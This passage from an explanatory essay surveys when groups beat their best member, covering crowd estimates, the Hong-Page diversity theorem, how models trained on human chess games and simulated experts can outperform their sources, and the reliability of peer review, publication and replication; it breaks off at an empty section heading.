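*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found more encouraging results in decentralized networks, where everyone had equal influence. Group estimates there became more accurate after participants saw each other's answers. Estimates were more likely to get worse in centralized networks, where one person had far more influence than the rest. The experiment randomly assigned participants to a control condition or to one of these two kinds of network, each with 40 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories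 in food and could revise their answers after seeing those of others.

Network structure alone does not explain why the two experiments disagree, because the Zurich groups were decentralized too, with every student seeing the same information about the others. A better explanation starts with how much each person revises their guess. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the group's mean, the variance shrinks but the mean stays the same. The mean changes only if some people move a larger fraction than others. Suppose the judge who guessed 1,210 pounds keeps that guess while the other two keep moving toward the mean. The mean then drifts from 1,230 toward 1,210. If the judge who guessed 1,330 is the one who doesn't move, it drifts toward 1,330. Influence therefore helps when accurate people revise their guesses less than inaccurate ones, although a group that converges on its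 best member's answer cannot beat that member.

The starting estimates also matter. In Zurich, the group's error did fall slightly when students saw the mean. Most of them had guessed too low, and a few huge guesses had raised the mean, so seeing it moved the others up toward the truth. If most students had guessed too high, the same feedback would have made their estimates worse. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results with a mathematical model and concludes that whether social influence helps or harms a group depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with.

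*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. When the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their center, groups had smaller errors if influence was decentralized. When a few estimates were extremely high, centralized influence was better, because those estimates can strongly shift a plain average, while a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be one of the few people who made them. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes centralization as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds, but Almaatouq and colleagues found no support for preferring decentralized groups on every task. They studied only numerical estimates, and counted one method as better if it was closer to the truth more often, which ignores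 how bad its worst misses were.

### Can diversity beat ability?

Groups also search for solutions, and the best-known claim about this is the title of a paper by Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They tested it in a computer simulation, placing 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and giving each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver, or agent, had three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It looked that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to an improvement. Agents in a group took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped, until none could improve the solution.

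Hong and Page compared the ten agents that did best alone with ten random ones. Over 50 trials, the best agents averaged 92.56 as a group and the random agents 94.53. With step lengths of up to 20, the gap widened, with averages of 93.52 and 96.08. A group gets stuck only where all of its members do, and the best agents got stuck in the same places because they tended to use similar steps.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, assuming that no agent can always find the best solution, that for any other solution some agent can find an improvement, and that one agent is better than all the others. They showed that if we draw a large enough pool of agents at random, with repeats allowed, then for some group size a random group will outperform the best agents in the pool.

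The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both results. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she gave a counterexample to the theorem in which two solutions have equal value, so an agent can move between them without improving anything. Ruling out ties fixes this, but she argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Suppose each face of a die represents a different agent. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. The fifty best agents from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the top one. Copies get stuck in the same places, so the second group is no better than one agent. The first group does better because it contains that agent and five others. An employer choosing among real applicants can't clone them, so the theorem offers no guidance on hiring.

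Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. She built groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (Kuehn, 2017) called Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but found her discussion of randomness valuable. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) answered the point about randomness with further simulations. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares steps position by position, so it treats the agents (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they use the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, without any randomness, and these clearly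 beat random groups. This is good evidence that the groups benefited from variety of methods rather than from randomness.

The original result does not show that organizations should generally prefer diversity to expertise. Grim and colleagues replicated it with groups of nine on 1,000 circles of values, which they call landscapes, and the random group won on 97.6 percent of them. But an agent who did well on one random landscape was no more likely to do well on another, so the "best" agents were just lucky. They then made the landscapes smoother by setting random values only at some points and drawing straight lines between them, and skill carried over from one landscape to the next. Once the random points were on average more than four places apart, the group of best agents won narrowly. Random groups regained the lead when agents could choose from a much wider range of steps.

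*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* changes the original assumptions about clones and random selection and presents a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that ability beats diversity. Hélène Landemore, a prominent defender of the original theorem, used it to argue for democracy, but in *Revisiting Plato's Cave* (2024), she and Sakai call the theorem controversial and its model of deliberation crude.

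This dispute is about which group to choose, but both of Hong and Page's groups easily beat the best individual. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone, while the group of top agents scored 93.2 and the random group 94.7. The groups could do this because each agent saw the exact value of every solution it tried, so none could replace a good solution with a worse one. Boris and Carla can't see which answer is right, so they sometimes outvote Ana when she is correct. If a group's members can reliably recognize a better answer, as mathematicians often can with a proof, only one of them needs to find it.

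## Can a model outperform everyone it learned from?

A model that learns from many people's separate answers has to combine them itself. No editor has removed the wrong answers, and nothing in the training data marks them. Zhang and colleagues ask when such a model can still "transcend" the people it learned from, meaning that it outscores the best of them. They compare average scores over a set of test questions, so the model doesn't have to beat that person on every question.

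### Why exact imitation is not enough

A perfect imitator at temperature 1 could not beat Ana on the forum question, because it reproduced the average of the three people's answers. The same limit applies to a whole test if each demonstrator supplies an equal share of the answers to every question. On each question, the learner's expected score is the average of the demonstrators' expected scores, and since their weights never change, so is its score on the whole test. If k demonstrators have overall scores R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₖ, then:

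learner's score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

The best demonstrator scores at least as high as this average, however much the demonstrators' skills differ. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each write half the answers in both fields, the learner's score is halfway between theirs.

The proof doesn't apply if the learner picks answers in another way, such as at a lower temperature. It also doesn't apply if some people write more than others about certain questions, or if the test includes questions nobody answered. Researchers have produced transcendence in each of these cases, though sometimes only with simulated demonstrators.

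### Low temperature as a majority vote

Suppose two chess players often face the same position. One finds the right move 40 percent of the time and otherwise loses the queen. The other finds it equally often but otherwise loses a rook. In an equal mixture of their moves, the right move has a probability of 0.4 and each blunder has a probability of 0.3. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator of this mixture finds the right move 40 percent of the time, like either player. Near temperature 0, it finds the right move almost every time, because that move is the most common.

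Zhang and colleagues treat this as a majority vote. Each recorded move counts as one vote, so a player votes every time the position comes up. If each player voted only once, for the move they usually make, the right move would get no votes. With repeated votes it wins, because the players' mistakes differ. It also doesn't need a majority. A jury choosing between two options needs members who are right more often than not, but with many options, the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one.

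Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always giving the most probable answer would outscore the best demonstrator. This can happen even with a single demonstrator. If an expert knows every answer but picks at random one time in five, a model trained on the expert's answers can outperform the expert at low temperature because it leaves out the random picks.

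### Chess players and their imitators

Chess is a good test because we can compare players by who wins. In many other tests, researchers treat human answers as the truth, so the tests can't show when a model has surpassed humans, as Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*.

Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on games people had played on the website Lichess. The first network learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players rated up to 1300, and the third from players rated up to 1500. Each game was a line of text listing the moves and the result, and the networks learned only to predict the next character. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or anyone's rating. Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths. A network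 that couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. At temperature 1, they did not exceed their caps, as the proof predicts. The network with a cap of 1500 did not clearly exceed its cap at any temperature.

None of this is strong chess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the average rating on Lichess was 1525 and that only 5 percent of players were below 1000. The network with the lowest cap learned from some of the weakest players on the site and played about as well as an average one.

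Most of the network's improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues compared the moves it made at low temperature in 100 games with the moves it would have made at temperature 1. Low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

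To explain why the third network failed, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players disagreed. They used entropy, scaled so that it is 0 when everyone makes the same move in a position and 1 when all legal moves are equally popular. An even split between two of 20 legal moves gives about 0.23. Average entropy over roughly 3,000 common positions per dataset fell as the rating cap rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. If so, low temperature would have fewer random errors to remove when a network learns from stronger players.

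This evidence is suggestive at best. It compares only three datasets and includes only positions that occurred more than 100 times, mostly openings and endgames. Nearly every position in the middle of a game occurs once, so disagreement between players can't be measured there. The theory has a similar gap, because it assumes every demonstrator has a known way of handling every position.

Maia, an earlier set of nine chess networks, also complicates the explanation. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each network to predict human moves, using 12 million Lichess games between players in a single band of 100 rating points. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Maia receives the current position and the last few moves, and plays the move it rates most probable without looking ahead, which amounts to a temperature of 0. The network trained on the 1100 band plays at about 1500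 (its Lichess profile shows 1502 in rapid chess), and Zhang and colleagues credit this observation with inspiring their work.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version of Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from. They compare the lowest version to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose mistakes average out. They give no figures for the higher versions. But if the versions trained on 1500-rated and 1900-rated players also exceed their sources, those players still make plenty of scattered mistakes, and a lack of diversity can't fully explain why Zhang and colleagues' third network failed. That network may instead have made new mistakes that offset the gain from averaging out the players' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' networks have to work out where the pieces are from a list of moves, while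 Maia is given the board position.

Maia can play better than the people it learned from and still play like a person. The 1100 version wins as often as a 1500-rated player, but it best predicts the moves of players rated about 1200. It also makes the mistakes that many people share. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. The Maia models predict that people stop playing this move at a rating of around 1500. A committee of weaker players would choose it every time. Even when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time.

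Learning from results improves performance much more. Leela, an engine with a similar design, learns by playing against itself, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that it can go from random moves to a rating of 3000 in 12 million games. Maia's lowest version learned from the same number of human games and reached 1500. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect in their own networks as "just denoising of errors" and say that it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. They also found that lowering the temperature made several language models better at answering questions about Wikipedia passages. But they did not compare those models with the people who wrote their training text, so this result shows only that the mechanism is not specific to chess.

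### Weak demonstrators with different mistakes

Abreu and colleagues call this route skill denoising and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three with simulated experts whose knowledge they could control. They made up 54,500 facts about some 25,000 invented people, places and works, so that no existing model could already know them. The experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss", and a language model learned from these paragraphs. To test the model, Abreu and colleagues gave it the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it filled in the right name.

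In the denoising test, each expert had the right belief about only 20 percent of the facts. Their other beliefs were false but plausible, such as one person's name in place of another's. A model that learned from 100 such experts was right more than 80 percent of the time at temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right name, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model was right only about as often as the experts. Abreu and colleagues made the experts' errors independent, but real people's errors often are not.

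The test also shows how far a model must depart from imitation to denoise its sources. If the sources are right 20 percent of the time, a model that is right 80 percent of the time gives correct answers four times as often as they do. When demonstrators contribute equally to every question, a model can outperform the best of them only by departing from imitation in this way, and larger gains require larger departures. This matters for any safety guarantee that relies on staying close to human behavior.

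### Specialists who write about what they know

Skill selection doesn't require any departure from imitation. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer questions in both fields. Each is right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's. Each also writes 90 percent of the text in their own field and 10 percent of the text in the other's. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 answers a legal question as the lawyer would with probability 0.9 and as the cryptographer would with probability 0.1, so it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The same calculation applies to cryptography.

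| Test | Lawyer | Cryptographer | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90% | 30% | 84% |
| Cryptography | 30% | 90% | 84% |
| Both fields equally | 60% | 60% | 84% |

The imitator beats both experts on the combined test by 24 points while exactly reproducing the distribution it learned from. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because the experts no longer have equal weights on every question. All of the gain comes from how much each expert chooses to write in each field. If each wrote half the text in both fields, the imitator would score 60 percent, the same as either expert. If each wrote only 10 percent of the text in their home field, it would score 36 percent.

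The imitator still does worse than each specialist in that specialist's own field. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best person over a whole set of questions, which selection can achieve, and beating whoever is best on each question, which it can't.

Low temperature would help only with some kinds of error. Suppose the lawyer knows the answer to every legal question but slips at random one time in ten. Always giving the most probable answer would remove the slips, and the imitator would be right every time. But if the lawyer is consistently wrong about one legal question in ten, the most probable answer to each of those questions is the lawyer's wrong one. Low temperature would then remove the cryptographer's bad legal advice but leave the lawyer's mistakes, and the imitator would score 90 percent.

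Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that two experts must meet for selection to work. For each question, take the first expert's expected score minus the second's, and multiply it by the first expert's share of the text minus the second's. The average of these products over the test must be positive. On legal questions, the lawyer leads by 0.6 in accuracy and 0.8 in share of the text, which gives 0.48. On cryptography, both differences are negative, so the product is still positive, and again 0.48. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that selection works. If the lawyer were better in both fields and wrote most of the text in both, the average would be positive, but the imitator would still do worse than the lawyer.

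Abreu and colleagues also tested selection with simulated experts who each knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfectly accurate, and it was more accurate when the experts stuck more closely to what they knew. But the researchers used temperature 0 unless they specified another setting, so this result probably combines selection with denoising. The arithmetic of the lawyer and the cryptographer is better evidence that selection works by itself.

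Cunningham argues that language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about what they know. He adds that a model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. On conspiracy theories and partisan politics, he says, the people who write the most may be the least accurate, and a model that imitates them would then do worse than an average person.

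### Choosing whom to imitate

A user can also select demonstrators directly, if the model has learned to associate them with a label. Recent versions of Maia use players' ratings as the label. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a 79-million-parameter network that takes both players' ratings as input along with the position. According to the project's site, Maia Chess, its engine can play at any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. A user who chooses 2600 gets an imitation of strong players, even though the network has also learned from weak ones.

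Such a network may have more skill than it shows. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examined Maia-2 with probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept, such as a threat to a particular piece, from a network's internal activity. Probes trained while Maia-2 imitated players at one level remained accurate at other levels. This suggests that when the network imitates a beginner who overlooks a threat, it still represents the threat internally. Having it imitate a stronger player may therefore change how it uses this information more than what information it has.

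In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) built selection into the network itself. They trained ten copies of a chess network, each on one grandmaster's games, and combined the best five. Small added components called routers choose which two of the five to use at each stage of the calculation. They scored each network by its results against Stockfish's weakest setting, counting a draw as half a win. The original network scored 54 percent, the best single-grandmaster network about 66, and the combined network about 69. The combined network also beat a network trained on all the grandmasters' pooled games, and combined networks whose parts were trained on random portions of those games. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping the players' styles separate and choosing between them.

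But the combined network outperformed poor imitations of the grandmasters, not the grandmasters themselves. The ten players had an average rating of 2,817, and none would struggle against Stockfish's weakest setting. The networks often lost by making illegal moves, which the single-grandmaster networks did in roughly 13 to 22 percent of games. Blocking illegal moves raised the scores of the best five by 11 to 15 points. Some of the combined network's advantage may therefore come from correcting errors that the grandmasters never made.

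### Estimating who is skilled

When good and bad demonstrators write equally often about everything, selection can't help. Dawid and Skene addressed a version of this problem in 1979 with a method that estimates how often each of several observers makes mistakes, even when the right answers are unknown. It uses the pattern of agreement among the observers, and it can give more weight to the reliable ones. Disagreement also seems to help models learn. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Uma and co-authors, which found that models tend to do better when they learn from all of the annotators' conflicting labels than from the majority label alone.

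Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, applied the idea to actions. Their method knows which demonstrator took each action, but not how skilled anyone is. It assumes that each person mixes the best behavior with random choice:

probability of an action = ρ × (its probability under the best behavior) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions)

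Here ρ is the person's skill in the current situation, from 0 to 1. With four possible actions, someone with a skill of 0.8 takes the best one 85 percent of the time. The method searches for the behavior and skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable.

Beliaev and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that had to unlock a door, get past a strip of lava and reach a goal. Each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at one of these tasks and acted almost at random on the other two. The method scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their specialties, the best of them scored 0.90 and the method scored 0.86. The method also correctly ranked five groups of human chess players from their endgames, without using their ratings.

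The assumption that bad actions are random makes the method vulnerable to shared mistakes. If most people make the same error in the same situation, the method treats the error as correct and the few who avoid it as unskilled. Although the method uses no reward, it goes beyond pure imitation because it tries to recover and follow a way of acting that may be better than anything the demonstrators did.

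In weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and co-authors described in 2023, a large language model learns a task from a weaker model's answers and outperforms that teacher. Zhang and colleagues see this as part of the same general phenomenon. But the large model has usually learned a great deal from human text beforehand, and the teacher's answers may mainly show it which task to do. In that case, it has outperformed its latest teacher but not everyone it learned from.

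### Answers that nobody had

Selection requires at least one demonstrator to know the answer, while skill generalization covers questions that none of them could answer. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film, and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but a model that learned from both might be able to.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on the experts' individual facts and on 80,000 examples that joined two facts known to the same expert, to show it how such questions work. It correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that required facts from two different experts. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type, such as the most common award, would have scored 20 percent. The model recalled individual facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining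 them. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples, and rewording the individual facts in several ways raised it to 37 percent.

Accuracy rose to over 60 percent when the model learned to write out the intermediate step, naming the film's writer before the award. Some expert could then answer each step, so, as Abreu and colleagues note, the model could generalize by selecting the right expert for each one. This suggests one way an imitator could exceed its sources while staying close to them. Some demonstrator might have written each step, but none could have written the whole sequence from their own knowledge.

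Abreu and colleagues explain why a network might learn to combine facts. It could memorize each joined example, or store the individual facts once along with a rule for joining them. If training favors the simpler solution, it should favor the rule once the joined examples outnumber the individual facts by enough to offset the rule's own complexity. In the experiment there were 80,000 joined examples and about 54,500 individual facts, yet the model still got most of the new questions wrong when it answered directly. Any preference for simplicity was apparently too weak to produce a general rule.

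Cunningham calls a similar mechanism interpolation and shows it with a small mathematical model. In a simplified version, two engineers know that a factory makes 100 units a day. One has seen it make 70 without machine A, and the other has seen it make 80 without machine B. A learner with both records can infer that losing both machines would leave 50 units, which neither engineer could have worked out alone. But this is right only if the two losses add up, an assumption that neither engineer has checked. If machine B finishes some of the parts that machine A makes, losing both might reduce output no more than losing machine A alone.

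A model could also find a pattern that none of its sources had noticed. Cunningham imagines one that learns from centuries of astronomical records containing an undiscovered cycle. If a user asks where Venus will be on a certain date, the model should answer as an astronomer would, without using the cycle. But if the prompt is the start of an observation record for that date, the most accurate continuation uses the cycle, and the model might get it right. Both answers would faithfully predict human text, but only the second would be superhuman. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had done this, and Abreu and colleagues do not include what they call skill discovery in their three routes.

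## What do editing, peer review and joint work add, and what do they distort?

An institution can improve a model's training data before training begins, as the imaginary editor of the legal forum did by filtering out most of the wrong replies. Real editors rarely know which answers are right, and they ask for changes as well as selecting. In some institutions, people write the work together from the start. Researchers have studied all of these activities, but few have compared a group with its best member.

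### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its own selection by having two independent committees review the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as program chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent.

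These figures make the committees look more consistent than they are, because the conference rejects most submissions and two committees will often reject the same paper by chance. In 2021, the committees accepted 22.7 percent of the papers on average. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They disagreed about a third less often than that. Two editors as reliable as the imaginary one would have disagreed 60 percent less often than chance. One NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted.

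A stricter filter would not have helped. The conference gives its most promising papers a talk or a "spotlight". One committee chose 29 papers for these and the other 25, but they agreed on only three. A developer who trained a model only on these papers would be using a selection only slightly more consistent than a random one.

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much reviewers have in common. They split each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so personal opinion accounted for about half of the variance in scores after correcting for leniency. This implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers. Averaging three reviewers cuts the variance of the personal part to a third, so the average scores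 of two committees should have a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, which would make their opinions look more alike than those of reviewers who hadn't conferred. But in 2021 the correlation was about as low before the reviewers' discussion (0.575) as after it (0.586), so reviewers may have less in common than the model implies.

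Neither test shows whether a committee judges better than its best reviewer, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Cortes and Lawrence used citations as a substitute for merit. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The contrast may be partly an artifact, because the narrow range of scores among accepted papers weakens any correlation, and citations measure popularity as well as merit. Even so, one rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A learner trained on accepted papers will probably see fewer of the worst submissions, but it can learn little from the selection about which good papers are excellent.

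### Before and after review

Review also changes the papers that get through. *The effectiveness of journal peer review* (Fletcher and Fletcher, 2011) describes a study by Goodman and colleagues of manuscripts at *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Between submission and publication, the manuscripts improved on 33 of 34 measures of quality, all of which assessed the report rather than the research behind it. The largest gains were in areas the editors cared about most, such as discussing a study's limitations and moderating the tone of its conclusions.

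Later studies found smaller effects. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, compared 56 preprints, or papers posted before review, with their published versions. They measured the share of necessary details, such as the statistical tests used, that each version reported. The average rose from 67.6 to 72.3 percent, but the share fell in 15 of the 56 papers. The average gain was 4.7 points, or 3.3 without conflict-of-interest statements, which journals usually require on submission.

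Comparisons like these can't show that reviewers caused the improvement, since authors also revise on their own. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a randomized trial at a Spanish medical journal. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. Some also went to a statistician, and for some the journal suggested that the reviewers use a checklist. Two evaluators who did not know how each manuscript had been reviewed scored 115 manuscripts before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180. Manuscripts without a statistician improved by about 4.6 points, and those with one by about 10. Adding a statistician therefore roughly doubled the improvement, though the extra gain was modest compared with the differences between manuscripts, whose initial scores had a standard deviation of 19. The checklists, which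 reminded reviewers what to look for, had no significant effect.

Review changes a paper's findings less often than its presentation. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with their published versions. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2 percent of the abstracts on COVID-19 and 7.2 percent of those on other subjects. Only one published abstract contradicted its preprint. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* found that conclusions changed in 24 percent of 139 studies with several versions. But a third of the changes in results came with a change in sample size, so new data probably explains some of them.

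Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* found a larger effect. In *Changes to Research Article Abstracts Between Submission and Publication*, Kotanidis, Gorey and colleagues followed papers submitted to their journal, including some that it rejected and other journals later published. Physicians compared the submitted and published abstracts of each clinical trial, without knowing which was which, on how they described the design, main outcome, side effects and conclusion. On average, the published version was better on 0.9 of these four points. At least one point improved in 72 percent of abstracts in the five most cited general medical journals and in 48 percent of those in other journals.

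These studies compare a published paper with its own first draft, not with what the best of its authors and reviewers could have written alone. They support only the claim that revision makes reports somewhat clearer and more complete. Revision does much less to make them true. Fletcher and Fletcher point out that reviewers are too far from the data to notice most careless or fraudulent collection. Review may therefore make a paper clear and suitably cautious without correcting a wrong result.

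### Encyclopedias, chess and mathematics

In 2005, the journal *Nature* tested joint writing by sending experts pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per entry) and 123 in *Britannica* (about three per entry). Each encyclopedia had four serious errors.

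Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called on Nature to retract its comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia. It objected that Nature had taken some text from a yearbook and a children's edition, had sent one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, and had not checked its reviewers' claims. It also pointed out that even by Nature's own count, Wikipedia had a third more errors, though the headline said it came "close". Nature (2006) refused, replying that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that reviewers who didn't know the source would have no reason to treat one more harshly.

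Nature's reply is convincing about mistaken reviewers, because their errors should have affected both encyclopedias. It is less convincing about excerpts, because a reviewer who sees only part of a long article will report omissions that the rest of the article covers. Nature also noted that *Britannica* disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points, so even if all its objections were right, more than half of the reported errors would stand. The test therefore supports the claim that Wikipedia's science entries were somewhat less accurate than *Britannica*'s in 2005, but it is too old to describe Wikipedia now.

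It also compared two institutions and didn't test Wikipedia against its best editor. The specialists who reviewed the entries found mistakes in both encyclopedias, so on those points a single expert knew better than either institution. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis* found that the two encyclopedias tended to have more errors on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.57. This may be because some subjects are hard for everyone to write about, or because some reviewers were stricter than others. Each reviewer judged both entries on a topic, so the data can't separate these explanations.

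In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the top-ranked chess player in the world, played White against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team discussed the position online, received suggestions from four young advisers, and chose each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game.

The World Team almost certainly played better than its typical member, who would have lost to Kasparov quickly. We don't know whether it played better than its best member, because none of its strongest players faced Kasparov alone under the same conditions. Voters often followed one adviser, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, who suggested a new move early in the game and organized much of the later analysis, so their votes lacked the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes. Thousands of independent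 votes would probably have produced much weaker chess.

The strongest case for joint work comes from mathematics. In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath project by inviting anyone to work on a research problem in the comments of his blog. The participants wanted to find a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large grids that had previously been proved only by indirect methods. After about six weeks, they had the outline of a proof. Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists, took part, and neither had found such a proof alone, though nobody knows what either would have achieved with six weeks of uninterrupted work.

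A later Polymath project allows a better comparison because its progress can be measured by a single number. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. A Polymath group improved his method and reduced this bound to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then used a different method to reach 600. He then joined the group, which combined his ideas with its own and reached 246. Maynard might have improved on 600 by himself, but this is still the clearest case here of a group surpassing its best member. Mathematicians can check a proof, so the group could keep each improvement and discard failed attempts, which encyclopedia editors and judges often cannot do.

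### Results that get published

Selection can make an archive less accurate than the work it selects from. One cause is publication bias, in which positive or striking results are published more often than negative ones. Suppose honest researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their tests detect half of the true ideas and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false ones. If a journal printed every result, 90.5 percent of its results would be correct, mostly because the tests would find no support for 855 of the false ideas. If it printed only positive results, it would publish 50 true findings and 45 false ones, so 53 percent would be correct.

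Researchers can also choose which results to report. If a trial measures five unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Registering the main outcome in advance is meant to stop researchers from choosing a significant one afterward. *Prevalence of prospective registration and primary outcome discrepancies* examined a random sample of trials published in 2024. About half had registered in advance, and about a third of those reported a substantially different main outcome. Some trials are never published, which JAMA Network Open's *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* describes as a major continuing problem, especially for trials without industry sponsors.

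Replication shows how much these practices matter. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36 percent of the replications. The New York Times (2026) reports that 39 percent of the replications matched the original results and that fewer than half of 50 experiments in cancer biology held up.

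*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences (2026)* covers more fields. Its researchers tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, usually with samples large enough to detect effects of the original size. They confirmed 55 percent of the claims, or 49 percent when each paper was weighted equally. Replication rates ranged from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen definitions of success.

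A failed replication doesn't prove that a claim was false. The researchers repeated only positive results, and some of these would look weaker the second time by chance alone. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Combining the two and correcting for likely bias gave evidence of some effect in 59 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the method, but the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. The literature therefore seems to be right more often about whether an effect exists than about how large it is, so an AI that imitated it faithfully would learn to exaggerate effect sizes.

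Journals don't always catch simpler problems either. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes attempts to recalculate the results of 64 recent articles in *Psychological Science* from the authors' data. Teams fully reproduced 58 percent when they started from the final dataset, but only 28 percent when they started from the raw data. Much of the difficulty lay in the cleaning and exclusions that came before the final analysis, so a failure often means that information was missing rather than that the result was wrong.

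### Writing for the reviewers

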